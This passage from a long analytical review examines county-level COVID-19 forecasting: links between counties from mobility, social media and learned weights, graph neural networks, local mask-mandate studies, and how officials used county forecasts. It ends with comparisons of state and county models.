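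Social media may offer a cheaper substitute. *Optimizing county-level infectious respiratory disease forecasts* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines Facebook ties with connections between places derived from Twitter users and their posts. The researchers report that this reduced the MAPE by 49% across almost 97% of 2,927 counties, with the largest improvements in urban and northeastern counties.

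That is about six times the reduction that Vahedi and colleagues found, but the two figures use different measures of error. Counties with few cases strongly affect the MAPE, so it can fall a lot with little change in the number of cases the forecasts miss. If the 49% is an average over only the counties that improved, it also leaves out the counties where the connections made the forecasts worse.

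### Links learned from case counts

A model can also work out for itself which counties help to predict each other. Vector autoregression does this, but with thousands of counties it has too many coefficients to estimate reliably. In *Neural Relational Autoregression for High-Resolution COVID-19 Forecasting*, Le, Ibrahim and colleagues at Facebook AI Research changed the method in two ways. They added a damping factor for local conditions, and they gave the model a prior, an assumption about the links that holds unless the data outweigh it. The equation is

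expected cases_i,t+1 = β_i,t × Σ_j Σ_ℓ w_ij,ℓ × cases_j,t−ℓ,

where j runs over all counties, including county i itself, and ℓ over the past few days. The weight w_ij is the strength of the link from county j to county i. The damping factor β_i,t lies between 0 and 1 and changes over time. A recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time and keeps a memory of it, estimates the factor from data such as mobility, weather, testing, doctor visits and a survey of symptoms.

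Suppose the model uses one past day of cases, and the forecast for county B gives a weight of 0.9 to its own cases and 0.3 to county A's. If county B had 100 cases today, county A had 200, and the damping factor is 0.8, the forecast for county B tomorrow is 0.8 × (90 + 60) = 120. If residents of county B start staying at home and the factor falls to 0.5, the forecast drops to 75. The factor reduces the effect of both counties' cases on the forecast. But restrictions in county A would affect the forecast for county B only later, once county A's cases fell.

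Links between counties have weights between 0 and 1. This rules out results like the negative coefficient for Brooklyn in the forecast for Manhattan.

Each link's weight is a logistic function of a number α, w = 1 / (1 + e^−α), where α has a normal prior. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, about a third of the weights are below 0.1 and another third are above 0.9. If the mean is −5 instead, about 71% are below 0.1 and 7% or 8% are above 0.9. The proportion of counties that the model treats as linked therefore depends on the prior's mean and standard deviation.

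Le and colleagues wanted many links between counties, because all counties had the same disease and none had much data of its own. Researchers who want to discover causes usually penalize links instead, so that only the best-supported ones remain. With 3,143 counties, there are almost 9.9 million possible links, counting each direction separately, but a full year of daily data contains only about 1.1 million counts. The data can't determine most of the weights, so the prior must strongly influence them.

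Le and colleagues compared the model with county forecasts that teams had submitted to the Hub from July 2020, and it ranked first by average absolute error over all horizons. It also usually beat county forecasts by Google and Columbia University from May and June. However, the comparison didn't include the Hub's ensemble, and the model may have used case counts that health departments had corrected since those forecasts were made.

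### Switching the links off

To test the links, Le and colleagues set every weight between different counties to zero and retrained the model. Without links, its forecasts were acceptable one or two days ahead but got worse quickly after that. The full model's advantage grew roughly exponentially with the forecast horizon. Removing the prior but keeping the links worsened the forecasts much less, and mostly at 13 days and beyond.

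The version without links was probably not a fair comparison. Its equation has no constant term, so its forecast is always a multiple of the county's own recent cases, and forecasts further ahead use its own earlier predictions as input. If cases are level but the model predicts growth of 5% a day, the forecast is 10% too high after two days and almost double the true value after 14. This would produce the exponential pattern even if no one traveled between counties. A forecast that repeats the last week's count avoids this problem, but Le and colleagues don't report how accurate it would have been.

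The links may also help for reasons unrelated to which counties they connect. Without links, the model will forecast zero cases forever for a county that recorded none in the days it uses as input. It will also scale up a small county's whole forecast if that county reports a backlog of 50 cases on one day. Adding up cases from hundreds of other counties gives a much smoother series, close to the national trend. A better comparison model would have used only each county's own cases and the national total. If it did as well as the full model, the millions of separate links would be unnecessary.

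### Why a predictive link is not proof of transmission

Le and colleagues relate their links between counties to Granger causality. One series Granger-causes a second if adding its past values significantly improves a forecast of the second that already uses all other available data, including the second's own past. The name is misleading because the test measures only whether one series helps predict another, and the result for two counties depends on which other data the forecaster has.

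Suppose travelers from a city carry the virus to county A after one week and to county B after two, and no one travels between the two counties. County A's cases will help predict county B's, so county A Granger-causes county B. If the forecaster adds the city's cases to the model, this link may disappear, because the city's cases provide the same information a week earlier.

The test can also miss real transmission. If commuters from county A infect people in county B every day, but the two outbreaks rise and fall together, county B's own past cases may already contain all the information that county A's could add.

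The links in this model are even weaker evidence of real connections between counties. In a standard vector autoregression, a coefficient of zero means no Granger causality. The logistic function never gives exactly zero, so by that rule every county would Granger-cause every other. A large weight is not much evidence of a real connection either, because Le and colleagues chose a prior that allows many large weights. They present the links as an aid to forecasting and acknowledge that their model is hard to interpret. A health officer deciding which roads to watch should rely on virus genomes instead of these weights.

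### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes graphs in which the nodes are places and the links are flows of people. A graph neural network starts with a few numbers for each county, such as its recent cases. It then updates every county's numbers in rounds, each time combining them with those of the linked counties. After the last round, it converts each county's numbers into a forecast. The network learns a rule for combining the numbers from past data and usually applies the same rule to every county, which is a form of pooling.

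Take three counties in a row, where county A is linked to county B and county B to county C. They start with values of 80, 20 and 0. In each round, a county's new value is half its own value plus half the average of its linked counties:

| | County A | County B | County C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| After one round | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| After two rounds | 40 | 30 | 20 |

After the first round, county C's value reflects only county B. After the second, half of its value of 20 comes from county A, although the two have no direct link. The rounds also shrink the gap between counties A and C from 80 to 20, and with more rounds the values would become too similar to tell which county had the outbreak. Kapoor and colleagues reduced this problem by adding each county's original data back in after every round.

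Their network was an early use of the method for COVID-19. They linked counties by Google's travel data, used two rounds with up to 32 of the strongest links in each, and included each county's own data from the previous seven days. They trained it on data from March and April 2020 and made next-day case forecasts in May for the 20 most populous counties.

The network's typical error was about 1.1% of cumulative cases, compared with 1.3% for a simple forecast that repeated the previous day's increase. Both errors are small because the counts are cumulative. For daily new cases, the network was typically off by a factor of about 2.2, the simple forecast by 2.6, and the best other neural network by 2.3.

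Hssayeni and colleagues object that a next-day forecast is less important because it depends so heavily on the previous day. One day is also too short to test travel links because of the delay between infection and a test result. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test their network without links, but they did add mobility data to other models. The data slightly improved two other neural networks' forecasts of cumulative cases but made one of them worse at forecasting daily cases. It also made a standard statistical model worse at forecasting both.

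Later graph networks cover far more counties. Sotomayor Valenzuela, Cramb and Wraith (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Stochastic Graph-Based Learning for Infectious Disease Forecasting*, included 3,218 counties and equivalents, including some in a US territory. They linked counties that share a border and gave every link the same strength. Their stochastic network produces a mean and a standard deviation for each county, then draws its prediction at random from the distribution they define. They trained it on data up to December 11, 2021, and tested it on weekly cases until October 2022. The test period included that winter's Omicron wave, which was much larger than anything in the training data.

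The network came closer to the height of the winter peak than four other graph networks did, but its forecasts ran one week late. This makes its accuracy at the peak less meaningful, because a forecast that repeats last week's count also reaches exactly the right height one week late. Sotomayor Valenzuela and colleagues didn't include such a forecast for comparison.

The paper's own tests are evidence against using the border links. The graph network's average error was 158 cases per county per week. Replacing the graph layer with one that uses only each county's own history, while keeping the rest of the model, reduced the error to 144. An even simpler network with neither links nor randomness had an error of 140.

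Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SpatialEpiBench*, found much the same with more models and data. They tested 11 models that use geographic neighbors, including several graph networks, on 11 datasets on COVID-19, influenza and other respiratory illness. They retrained every model repeatedly as new data arrived, instead of testing it on one fixed period. Most of the models forecast less accurately than simply repeating the last observed value, at horizons from one day to a month. This was true even during outbreaks, when the last value quickly goes out of date and data from neighbors should help most.

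These datasets were mostly for states or regions of similar size, where borders may matter less than they do between counties. Lyu and colleagues also tested US cases in 295 hospital referral regions, which are healthcare markets smaller than most states. At seven days, the best model with neighbors had an error of 0.845 on their scale, compared with 0.808 for repeating the last value. For states, the errors were 0.859 and 0.792. The gap was narrower in the smaller areas, but neighbors still didn't help. Counties are even smaller, so the result may not fully apply to them.

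The models may also have had too little data, since each learned from only the latest 100 days or weeks. But doubling this history in five of the datasets didn't change which model came first in any of them. A graph network performed best on influenza, so data from neighbors can sometimes help.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for a better way to use borders. They had an AI system, TusoAI, write and revise a forecasting model for 24 hours, with instructions to use geographic neighbors. It tried more than 250 ways of representing them. The final model was more accurate than repeating the last observed value on six of the 11 datasets, but it kept much of its improvement when they removed everything spatial. The reduced model still used the same fitted parameters for every place, so its advantage may have come partly from pooling data across places, which doesn't require links between them.

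This is strong evidence against using borders as the default, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test phone trips or friendships. A proper comparison would require running the same county model with borders, measured trips, learned links, and random links that keep each county's number of partners the same. If the random links worked as well as the others, the benefit would come from averaging over many counties, regardless of which ones. For now, measured trips seem the most sensible choice for a forecaster who wants links, because they can include air travel and can weaken when people stop traveling. But the gain of about 7% at one week is small, some of it may have other causes, and a company can withdraw the data at any time.

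## How does local policy affect the case for county forecasts?

In 2020, people often stopped traveling between counties because a government had told them to, and in many places that was the county government. Local policy gives two arguments for county forecasts, and they need different evidence. The first is accuracy, because when neighboring counties have different rules, a state model averages over different conditions and may fit none of them well. The second is usefulness, because officials who set a county's rules need numbers for that county, even if the state model is accurate for the state as a whole.

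### Which rules counties could set

County health officers in California had wide powers. The *Order of the Health Officer of the County of San Mateo* (2020), dated March 16, required residents to stay at home except for essential activities, work and travel. The health officer issued it under the state's Health and Safety Code, which made violations a misdemeanor, and asked the sheriff and police chiefs to enforce it. The stated reasons included 41 cases in the county and the danger that hospitals would run out of capacity.

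Five other Bay Area counties and the city of Berkeley announced the same order that day, according to San Mateo County's *Seven Bay Area jurisdictions order residents stay home* (2020). It took effect on March 17. *CovidCounties* (Arneson, Elliott and colleagues, 2020) dates California's statewide order to March 19. Policy in the six counties therefore differed from the rest of the state for only two or three days, and it did not differ among them. Such a short difference would barely show in case counts, so the order is a good example of local leadership but a poor argument for modeling counties separately.

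Differences in mask rules lasted longer. *Dataset: local government mask orders preceding statewide orders by US states* lists 35 California counties that required masks before the statewide order of June 18, 2020, and 37 Mississippi counties that did so before the statewide order of August 4. But it reports finding no earlier local order in 13 of the 34 states with statewide orders.

A Kansas law of June 2020 let a board of county commissioners replace a governor's health order with a less stringent one, according to the Kansas Legislature's summary, *Omnibus Governmental Response to 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The board first had to consult local health officials and find that the full order wasn't necessary to protect the county. It could also amend or revoke the orders of its own health officer.

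Georgia stopped local governments from going further than the state. According to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Gov Kemp extends pandemic emergency order to July 31* (2020), on July 15, 2020, Governor Brian Kemp suspended every state, county or municipal mask requirement that was stricter than his order, which only encouraged masks. At least 15 local governments had adopted such requirements, Associated Press' *Georgia Gov. Brian Kemp explicitly voids mask orders in 15 localities* (2020) reported. The state then sued Atlanta over its mask order and its return to tighter limits on going out. Network for Public Health Law's *Kemp v. Bottoms Unmasked* (2020) explains that Georgia law forbids local emergency orders that are "inconsistent" with the governor's. The state read this as ruling out stricter local rules, while the Network argued that a city could add protections as long as it also enforced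 the state's.

Many other states also barred local rules stricter than the state's, and some barred local governments from either tightening or loosening state rules on distancing and business closures, according to *How Preemption Can Lead to Inequity*. State law therefore affected how much policy varied between counties. A state model of Kansas in the summer of 2020 averaged over counties with and without mask rules, while a state model of Georgia after July 15 averaged over much less variation in those rules. People's behavior could still differ between Georgia's counties.

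### Kansas counties with and without a mask rule

The Kansas governor's mask order took effect on July 3, 2020. Van Dyke, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in County-Level COVID-19 Incidence*, compared the 24 counties that had a mandate as of August 11 with the 81 that had opted out and adopted none of their own. The table gives average new cases per day, with the state total added:

| | June 1–7 | July 3–9 | August 17–23 |
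|---|---|---|---|
| 24 counties with a mandate | 60 | 333 | 310 |
| 81 counties without | 40 | 59 | 118 |
| Kansas | 100 | 392 | 428 |

From early July to late August, the state total rose by only 9%, while cases fell slightly in one group of counties and doubled in the other. This is the pattern we would expect from the policy argument, and a forecast based on the state's trend would have been wrong for both groups. But a forecaster with county counts could have seen the two trends without knowing which counties required masks.

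Whether the mandates caused the difference is less clear. Cases per resident had risen by 467% in the mandate counties in the month before the order, compared with 50% in the others. Growth that steep seldom lasts, so some slowdown was likely even without mandates. A larger share of the mandate counties had other restrictions, such as limits on gatherings (13 of 24, compared with seven of 81). However, Van Dyke and colleagues found similar declines in mandate counties with and without those restrictions. When they moved six counties whose cities required masks into the mandate group, cases in that group leveled off instead of falling.

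Ginther and Zambrana (2021), in *Association of Mask Mandates and COVID-19 Case Rates, Hospitalizations, and Deaths*, followed Kansas counties into December. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in 15 counties that had a mandate throughout with the change in 68 that had none through October. When the mandate began, the counties with mandates had 15 daily cases per 100,000 residents and the others had five. By October 26 they had 21 and 44, so the rate had risen by 33 more in the counties without mandates. In the regression covering the whole period, mandates were associated with about 20 fewer daily cases per 100,000, or 60% of the average rate. The estimated reductions in hospitalizations and deaths were 60% and 65%.

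This design assumes that cases would have risen equally in both groups without the mandate, which is doubtful. The counties without mandates had few cases in July and were mostly less populous, and the national epidemic was shifting toward smaller places that fall. A later wave in those counties would produce the same pattern even if masks did nothing. Ginther and Zambrana call their result a lower bound on the effect of wearing masks because not everyone obeys a mandate, but that is true only if the two groups would otherwise have had similar epidemics.

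### Matched counties across the country

The largest study of county mask mandates, *The Effectiveness of Government Masking Mandates On COVID-19 County-level Case Incidence*, by Huang, Fisher and colleagues, came from PolicyLab and the University of Pennsylvania. It used data from 394 counties between March 21 and October 20, 2020. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers matched counties that introduced a mandate with counties that didn't but had similar population density, case numbers and acceptance of masks. Daily cases per resident were 23% lower in the mandate counties after four weeks, 33% lower after six weeks, and 16% lower over the six weeks as a whole.

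The effect of mask mandates varied between counties. PolicyLab's *New Study Shows Mask Mandates Associated with Reduction* (2022) reports a reduction of 48% at six weeks in large urban counties and no observable effect in suburban or rural ones. The reduction was 38% in counties that voted Republican in 2016 and 30% in those that voted Democratic. The effect began to fade everywhere between six and eight weeks.

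Matching makes this study more convincing than a plain comparison, but it can't remove every difference. A county may pass a mandate because its residents are already alarmed, and they might also stay home more. PolicyLab acknowledges that the mandate may have worked partly by signaling danger. Prasad, in *A new health affairs paper "proves" mask mandates slow covid-19*, considers the analysis well done but denies that it shows mandates slow the spread.

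Studies disagree on where mandates worked best. Three-quarters of the Kansas counties with mandates were outside metropolitan areas, where PolicyLab's result would suggest little effect. *Mask use in community settings in the context of COVID-19*, a review, includes a study of statewide mandates in which nonmetropolitan counties benefited most. Under a mandate, they were 67% less likely to have a rapid rise in cases, compared with 32% for large metropolitan counties. A modeler could not tell from this evidence whether to assign larger policy effects to urban or rural counties.

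A review from October 2025, *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies*, found a benefit in 11 of 13 studies of mask mandates, with the Texas statewide order among the exceptions. The review includes the Kansas results of Van Dyke and colleagues. Governments tend to impose mandates during surges, when cases would eventually fall anyway, so the studies could share a bias that counting them does little to correct. Mandates probably reduced cases for some weeks in 2020, at least in large cities, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

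### Why a real effect may not improve a forecast

Suppose the PolicyLab estimate is right and a mandate's effect grows linearly from zero on the first day to a 33% reduction in daily cases after six weeks. The reduction would then be 22% at four weeks and average 16.5% over the six weeks, close to the reported figures. At two weeks it would be 11%, so a forecaster who ignores a mandate that begins today would predict about 12% too many daily cases two weeks from now and about 6% too many over the whole two weeks. These errors are small compared with the usual errors of county forecasts.

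A new mandate would have almost no effect on deaths over the next two weeks, because most people who will die in that time have already caught the virus. A month-old mandate has changed the number of deaths, but its effect also shows in the county's recent cases. Knowing about a policy helps most between these two points, when it has started to prevent infections that would have appeared in the counts a week or two later.

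Altieri and colleagues tested a policy variable by adding an indicator for social distancing to the expanded fit, the part of their forecast that uses neighboring counties. The indicator was 1 if at least two weeks had passed since a county first introduced social distancing, and 0 otherwise. Adding it made some seven-day predictions infinite, so they had to penalize large coefficients. The average error of the combined forecast was still higher with the indicator (14.2 deaths) than without it (13.95).

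The test was too crude to show that policy is useless for forecasting. The indicator did not distinguish a ban on large gatherings from a stay-at-home order, and because it recorded only when distancing began, it stayed at 1 after a county reopened. Only six states lacked a statewide shelter-in-place order by April 15, according to Arneson and colleagues, so by May the indicator must have been 1 almost everywhere and couldn't explain why outbreaks differed between counties.

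A better policy variable might still produce misleading results, because policy responds to the epidemic. Atlanta's mayor tightened the city's rules in July 2020 after increases in cases that the mayor called "alarming". If most mandates begin while cases are rising, a regression can make it look as if mandates cause the rise. Policies are also hard to record. Van Dyke and colleagues counted 24 Kansas counties with a mandate, while Ginther and Zambrana counted 15. The counts differ largely because the two studies used different cutoff dates and definitions.

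The same order can also affect counties differently. *The enforcement of statewide mask wearing mandates to prevent COVID-19* (Jacobs, Ohinmaa et al., 2020) found that states left much of the enforcement to local agencies, and that police strongly preferred educating people to fining them. A model that includes only the date of the order will miss these differences.

Measuring behavior avoids some of these problems. PolicyLab's county model used the change in visits to nonessential businesses, averaged over the period from 14 to four days earlier, to estimate how fast the virus would spread. Such data reflect whether people complied with orders and also capture people who stayed home without one. But the model projected cases four weeks ahead, and future behavior was unknown, so PolicyLab assumed distancing would stay at its latest seven-day average.

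This assumption matters more as the horizon grows. For a date four days ahead, the model needs distancing data only up to today. For a date ten days ahead, it needs data up to six days from now, so just over half of the values are assumed. From the 15th day on, all of the values are assumed. The projection then depends entirely on behavior staying the same, although behavior is likely to change in a county that expects a surge.

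Future orders are just as hard to predict. San Mateo County's health officer restricted visits to nursing homes on March 11, changed school operations on March 13, issued another order on March 14 and replaced it with the stay-at-home order on March 16. A forecast made on March 12 that included every policy then in force would have been out of date the next day.

Ling, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Spatiotemporal impacts of human activities and socio-demographics during the COVID-19 outbreak*, let the effect of activity vary by place and time across 699 counties. More activity at workplaces and on public transit was associated with more cases in some counties and fewer in others. The association with fewer cases more likely arose because people stayed home when cases were rising, or because activity was correlated with something the model left out, than because going to work protected people.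 The differences between counties may therefore not be a reason to model them separately. Ling and colleagues were explaining past cases, so their results don't show whether activity data would have improved a forecast.

Among the mobility data used in county models, driving data stopped helping after July 2020 and phone data helped only slightly. Policy and mobility data seem to have helped modestly at best, and measures of people's behavior seem more promising than lists of government orders.

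### When residents cross the county line

A county's rules apply only within its borders, but its residents travel to other counties. In San Mateo County's announcement of the joint Bay Area order, Erica Pan, one of the health officers, argued that the counties had to act together because many people commute between them.

Suppose each infected person in county B infects 1.2 others, while a mask rule in county A lowers the number there to 0.9. Residents of county A spend 80% of their time at home and 20% in county B. If both counties start with 100 infections, the next round in county A has 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 infections from contacts at home and 0.2 × 1.2 × 100 = 24 from contacts in county B. Ignoring any effect of the visitors on county B, the epidemics develop as follows:

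| Round | County B | County A without travel | County A with travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 96 |
| 2 | 144 | 81 | 98 |
| 3 | 173 | 73 | 105 |

Infections in county A rise even though the rule works. A forecaster who knew about the rule but treated the county as isolated would predict 73 infections instead of 105. The problem gets worse if the rule leads people to cross the border, for instance when restaurants close in county A but stay open in county B.

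Spillovers also make policies look weaker than they are. In the third round, county A has 39% fewer infections than county B, but without travel it would have had 58% fewer. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* describes a comparison of border counties in Illinois, which had a stay-at-home order, with border counties in Iowa, which didn't. Nearby counties tend to be alike in other ways, which makes the comparison fairer, but more people also travel between them. The same problem may affect the PolicyLab study, which compared mandate counties with neighboring ones. In Kansas, the counties with mandates tended to cluster together, so fewer of their residents would have lived next to a county without a mandate.

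Spillovers therefore weaken the argument for treating each county separately. Where many people commute between counties, a forecast for one county must account for its neighbors' cases, and perhaps their rules too. If a group of counties adopts a common order, as the Bay Area did, it may make more sense to forecast for the whole group than for each county.

### How people used the forecasts

The best-described use of a county forecast is Response4Life's distribution of medical supplies. Altieri and colleagues divided each county's deaths among its hospitals in proportion to their number of employees. They then ranked every US hospital by deaths so far and by predicted deaths over the next seven days, and averaged the two percentiles. For example, if 30 deaths are predicted in a county and one hospital has 40% of the county's hospital employees, that hospital is assigned 12 of those deaths.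 If that puts it in the 90th percentile for predicted deaths, and it is in the 70th for past deaths, its score is 80. Each hospital's need was rated low, medium or high based on its score.

Altieri and colleagues say that the forecasts contributed directly to the distribution of supplies, but they don't say how many hospitals would have had a different rating without them. That number may be small, because half of the score came from past deaths, and hospitals with many past deaths usually had many predicted deaths too. Response4Life needed detailed local numbers to choose among hospitals across the country, but it wasn't setting policy for a county.

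California's health department launched a public forecasting tool in June 2020 to collect forecasts from several groups for the state, its regions and its counties. White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* that many local health departments stressed the need for forecasts at the scale where they made decisions. This is good evidence that local officials wanted county forecasts, although their accuracy varied between counties.

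White and colleagues also say that the tool helped inform stay-at-home orders, vaccine planning and statewide mask mandates, including the one California reinstated when Omicron emerged. They worked for the department that ran the tool, and they say that other evidence and policy considerations also informed these decisions. A statewide mandate is also weak support for county forecasts, since a state forecast could have served the same purpose.

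PolicyLab used its model to advise the White House Coronavirus Task Force, governors and community leaders, according to PolicyLab's *Forecasting COVID-19 Transmission Across Time in U.S. Counties*. The model also informed guidance for schools and, at its largest, covered 821 counties with 82% of the US population. CovidCounties, a website that showed local trends and estimated how many intensive-care beds each county needed, had over 15,000 visits in its first week in April 2020. Arneson and colleagues meant the site partly for policymakers, but the visits don't show that any policymakers acted on it.

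None of these accounts describes an official changing plans after seeing a county forecast. The San Mateo order refers to case counts and expected further increases, but it doesn't cite a forecast. Officials may well have changed their minds because of forecasts without leaving a record. The evidence so far shows that people consulted county forecasts, but there is much less evidence about whether the forecasts affected decisions.

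A forecast that changes a decision can look inaccurate afterward. Suppose a model predicts 200 hospital patients, so the county closes its bars and only 120 people need a bed. The forecast is 67% too high, even if it would have been right without the closure. White and colleagues note that forecasts may affect their own accuracy by changing people's behavior, but they didn't measure this.

### Early warnings in 97 counties

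Local officials may need to know when an outbreak will start more than how many cases it will bring. Timing matters especially for mask mandates if their effect fades after about six weeks, as PolicyLab found, because a county that imposes one too early may lose the benefit before cases surge.

Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, built an outbreak alarm and tested it in 97 counties between January 2020 and January 2022. They defined the start of an outbreak as the first week in which the reproduction number was above 1 with at least 95% probability. The alarm combined confirmed cases with online signals such as Google searches for symptoms and Twitter posts. For each county, it selected the signals that had risen before earlier outbreaks there and updated the selection after each new outbreak.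 A warning counted as early if it came one to six weeks before the outbreak.

The first outbreak in each county served only for training, which left 367 for the test. Stolerman and colleagues compared their method with a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever weekly cases increase:

| | Simple rule | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 337 | 254 |
| Warning in the same week | 23 | 30 |
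| Late warning | 1 | 26 |
| Signal rose but stayed below the threshold | 0 | 47 |
| Missed | 6 | 10 |
| False alarms | 617 | 110 |

The combined method gave early warning of 69% of outbreaks, compared with 92% for the simple rule, but only about 28% of its alarms were false, compared with 63% for the simple rule. These false-alarm rates leave out alarms that preceded a rise in cases too mild to count as an outbreak. Counting those alarms as false raises the rates to 34% and 71%.

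Some of the early warnings must have been luck. The counties averaged almost five outbreaks each in two years, so the six-week windows before them covered about 28% of all weeks, and an alarm at a random time would have had roughly that chance of counting as early. The method did much better than that, but its most common lead time was six weeks, the longest that counted, and some of those warnings may have had nothing to do with the outbreak that followed.

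The method gave early warning of 54 of the 62 outbreaks that began after December 1, 2021, compared with 200 of the 305 before. It may have improved because it had data from more outbreaks, or because Omicron was easier to detect. Stolerman and colleagues chose most of the counties because they were possible sites for vaccine trials or had more than a million residents, so most were not typical. Search data may work less well in places where fewer people use the internet.

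Stolerman and colleagues also ran the method on the 50 states. It gave early warning of 59% of state outbreaks, and 15% of its state alarms were false. For counties, it gave early warning of a larger share of outbreaks but had almost twice the rate of false alarms. They suggest that officials in counties with poor search data might use the state's warnings instead.

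## Do county data predict a county better than state data do?

A county can rely on its state's forecasts or warnings only if state data predict the county about as well as its own data do. Researchers have compared county and state data in two ways. Some forecast a county from its own data and from the state's, then compare the results. Others forecast the state, either from the state total or by adding up separate county forecasts.

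### Two tests of scale

Take a state with two counties of equal population. Cases double every week in county A and halve every week in county B:

| | Last week | This week | Next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| County B | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| State | 500 | 400 | 500 |

A forecaster who uses only the state total, which fell 20%, predicts 320 cases for next week. Splitting these equally gives 160 per county, which is 60% too low for county A and 60% too high for county B. Extending each county's trend predicts both correctly. The county forecasts are also better on the second test, because they add up to the correct total of 500, while the direct state forecast is 36% too low.

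County forecasts can do well in the second test and badly in the first. If the forecasts had been 450 for county A and 50 for county B, county B's forecast would have been wrong by half, but the total would have been exactly right.

The direct forecast is too low whenever counties grow or shrink at constant but different rates. The fastest-growing counties make up more and more of the total, so the total's growth rate keeps rising. In symbols, total_t² ≤ total_{t−1} × total_{t+1}, with equality only if all counties grow at the same rate. Real outbreaks slow as people become cautious or immune, which pushes the error the other way.

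### Dividing a state forecast among counties

Gopalakrishnan, Pethe and colleagues (2021), in *Globally local*, ran both tests on US data from January to August 3, 2020. They fitted a compartment model similar to SEIR separately to states, counties and clusters of counties, and let the transmission rate change wherever the case curve bent sharply.

For the first test, they divided each state forecast among its counties by population. The table shows how many times larger the MAPE was than when they modeled each county directly:

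| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, from state forecasts | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Cases, from cluster forecasts | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Deaths, from state forecasts | 20.6 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Deaths, from cluster forecasts | 8.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The study's main figures, 3 times worse for cases and 20 times worse for deaths, apply only to forecasts one week ahead. They also depend heavily on the choice to divide by population, which assumes that every county in a state has the same number of cases and deaths per resident. In New York, this method predicted seven times as many cases as the county model did.

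Dividing a state forecast among counties by population causes the largest errors for cumulative deaths, because it ignores the number of deaths each county is already known to have had. Suppose a county has 10% of its state's population but only 20 of the state's 1,000 deaths. The state model predicts a total of 1,050 deaths by next week, and the county's total rises to 21. Dividing the forecast by population gives the county 105 deaths, an error of 400%. Applying the same forecast's 5% growth to the county's 20 deaths gives 21, the correct total.

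The ratio of 20 mostly reflects how unevenly deaths were distributed among counties by the summer of 2020. It doesn't show that a state's trend is useless for predicting a county's trend. The ratio shrinks at longer horizons because the county model's error starts very small and grows, while dividing state figures among counties by population produces large errors from the first day.

Tampa General Hospital in Hillsborough County, Florida, used the county model in mid-June 2020 to decide whether to cancel surgeries to make room for COVID-19 patients. The model predicted that intensive-care demand would peak on July 26 and stay within capacity, so the hospital continued surgeries and didn't build a 40-bed overflow unit. Demand stayed below the roughly 350 beds available. This is clearer evidence that a forecast affected a decision than the accounts from public officials, although the hospital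 and IBM funded the study and their employees wrote it.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report an average error of 5.9% for total intensive-care demand one week ahead, and estimate that using a state model would have raised it to almost 20%. The 5.9% is low partly because the total includes patients without COVID-19, whose numbers were estimated from a recent average of actual patients. For example, if 60 of 300 patients have COVID-19 and the forecast for them is off by 15, the error is 25% for COVID-19 patients but 5% for the total.

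The estimate of almost 20% comes from multiplying 5.9% by 3.3, the ratio for confirmed cases. But that ratio is an average over all counties, and a populous county like Hillsborough probably had a case rate closer to its state's than most counties did. A state model also wouldn't have changed the part of the error that came from patients without COVID-19.

### Why cumulative counts flatter a forecast

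In *Robust estimation of SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in US counties*, Li and Gu (2021) forecast cumulative deaths in 2,277 counties from September 20, 2020. The correlation between predicted and recorded deaths was above 0.999 at both seven and 21 days. Each point in this calculation is one county's cumulative deaths on one day.

A forecast can score just as well without predicting a single death. Here are three invented counties:

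| | Deaths on forecast day | Deaths 21 days later |
|---|---|---|
| County A | 10 | 15 |
| County B | 100 | 120 |
| County C | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If the forecaster predicts no new deaths anywhere, the forecasts are 10, 100 and 1,000. Their correlation with the outcomes is 0.99998, although the forecaster has missed all 125 new deaths. The correlation is high because county C has about 100 times as many deaths as county A, and any forecast that starts from the current totals will reproduce this difference. Correlation also doesn't measure systematic errors, so forecasts of twice the true number in every county would have a correlation of 1.

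Li and Gu also calculated the correlation separately for each county and averaged the results, but this only partly solves the problem. Cumulative deaths can't fall unless someone corrects the data. If a county records ten deaths a day and the forecast is one a day, both totals rise in a straight line and their correlation is again 1.

About 95% of the later death counts fell inside the model's 95% intervals, which is a better sign that it worked. Comparing predicted with actual new deaths, both for the model and for a forecast that repeats the previous week's number, would have shown much more about the model's skill.

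Fitting a model to cumulative counts causes a different problem. If a laboratory reports ten false cases on Monday, they remain in the total on every later day, so the errors on different days are not independent. The total is also much smoother than the daily counts, which hides the noise. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, demonstrated the effect with 500 simulated outbreaks at each of three noise levels. When they fitted a simple model to cumulative cases, its 99% intervals for the basic reproduction number contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

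King and colleagues advise never fitting models to cumulative counts. Li and Gu fitted theirs to cumulative deaths but added a separate statistical model of the remaining errors, which may be why their intervals still had good coverage. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues fitted theirs partly to cumulative counts because fitting only daily cases sometimes produced a total that was too low.

### State and local parameters in Virginia

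Mokhtari, Mineo and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-method approach to modeling COVID-19 disease dynamics in the United States*, tested local data without dividing a state forecast. Their model follows five age groups in each county through infection, hospital care and recovery or death. They normally fitted settings such as the incubation period and the share of unreported infections to data for a whole state, but for three places in Virginia they also fitted them to local data. Two of the three are independent cities, which count as county equivalents.

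The table gives the errors in cumulative cases after four weeks, on November 28, 2020. A negative number means the forecast was too low.

| | Fitted to the state | Fitted locally |
|---|---|---|
| Richmond City | −11.3% | −6.9% |
| Montgomery County | −15.4% | −7.8% |
| Norfolk City | −8.4% | −4.0% |

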